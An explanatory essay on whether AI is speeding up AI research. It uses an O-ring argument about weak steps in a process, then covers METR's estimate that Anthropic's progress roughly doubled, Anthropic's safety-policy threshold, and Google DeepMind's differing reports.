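Suppose a job has ten steps, nine done at 99% quality and the tenth at 50%. Multiplying these gives 46% for the whole job. Perfecting the nine good steps raises that only to 50%, but raising the weak step to 90% gives 82%. A company that puts another thousand agents on the steps they already do well therefore gains little.

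AI research seems to have weak steps of this kind. OpenAI's success rates are 79% for checks on training runs and 25% for complex inference code. If the results are independent, a project that needs one of each succeeds about 20% of the time, far below the 52% average of the two rates. OpenAI warns that a failure at any part of the research process "can constrain the entire loop".

In *O-Ring Automation*, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the argument to jobs. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. The remaining work also becomes more valuable, because its quality multiplies the quality of everything the machines do. Wages can therefore rise while automation is partial, and forecasts that add up the tasks machines can do will probably overstate job losses.

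The argument is weaker when people can catch a bad step and redo it, as when a programmer throws away a bad function and asks for another. It applies best to steps whose faults are found too late to fix, such as the failed seal on Challenger or the choice of a wrong research question.

### How much faster whole laboratories became

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on how much agents speed up a whole research process. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% range: 1.5 to 2.8).

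*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This matches Kwa's estimate, though both numbers are so uncertain that the match may be a coincidence.

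Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code, yet progress was only twice as fast. Amdahl's law predicts a gap like this, but the gap doesn't show that the limit is near, because a process that can eventually run ten times faster must first reach twice its original speed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted that analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

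Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when research progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. This is an operational definition based on the speed of research, not on what any one system can do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

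Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly accelerated its research. According to Decrypt, the company's own capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International later quoted Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect grew quickly or the two statements used different standards for a large effect.

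The difference between the two companies could be real. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as it would if Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals. But Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Differences in how the companies work could also matter. At Google, most code changes still needed a person's help, and if those people were already busy, adding agents would mostly have left more changes waiting for them.
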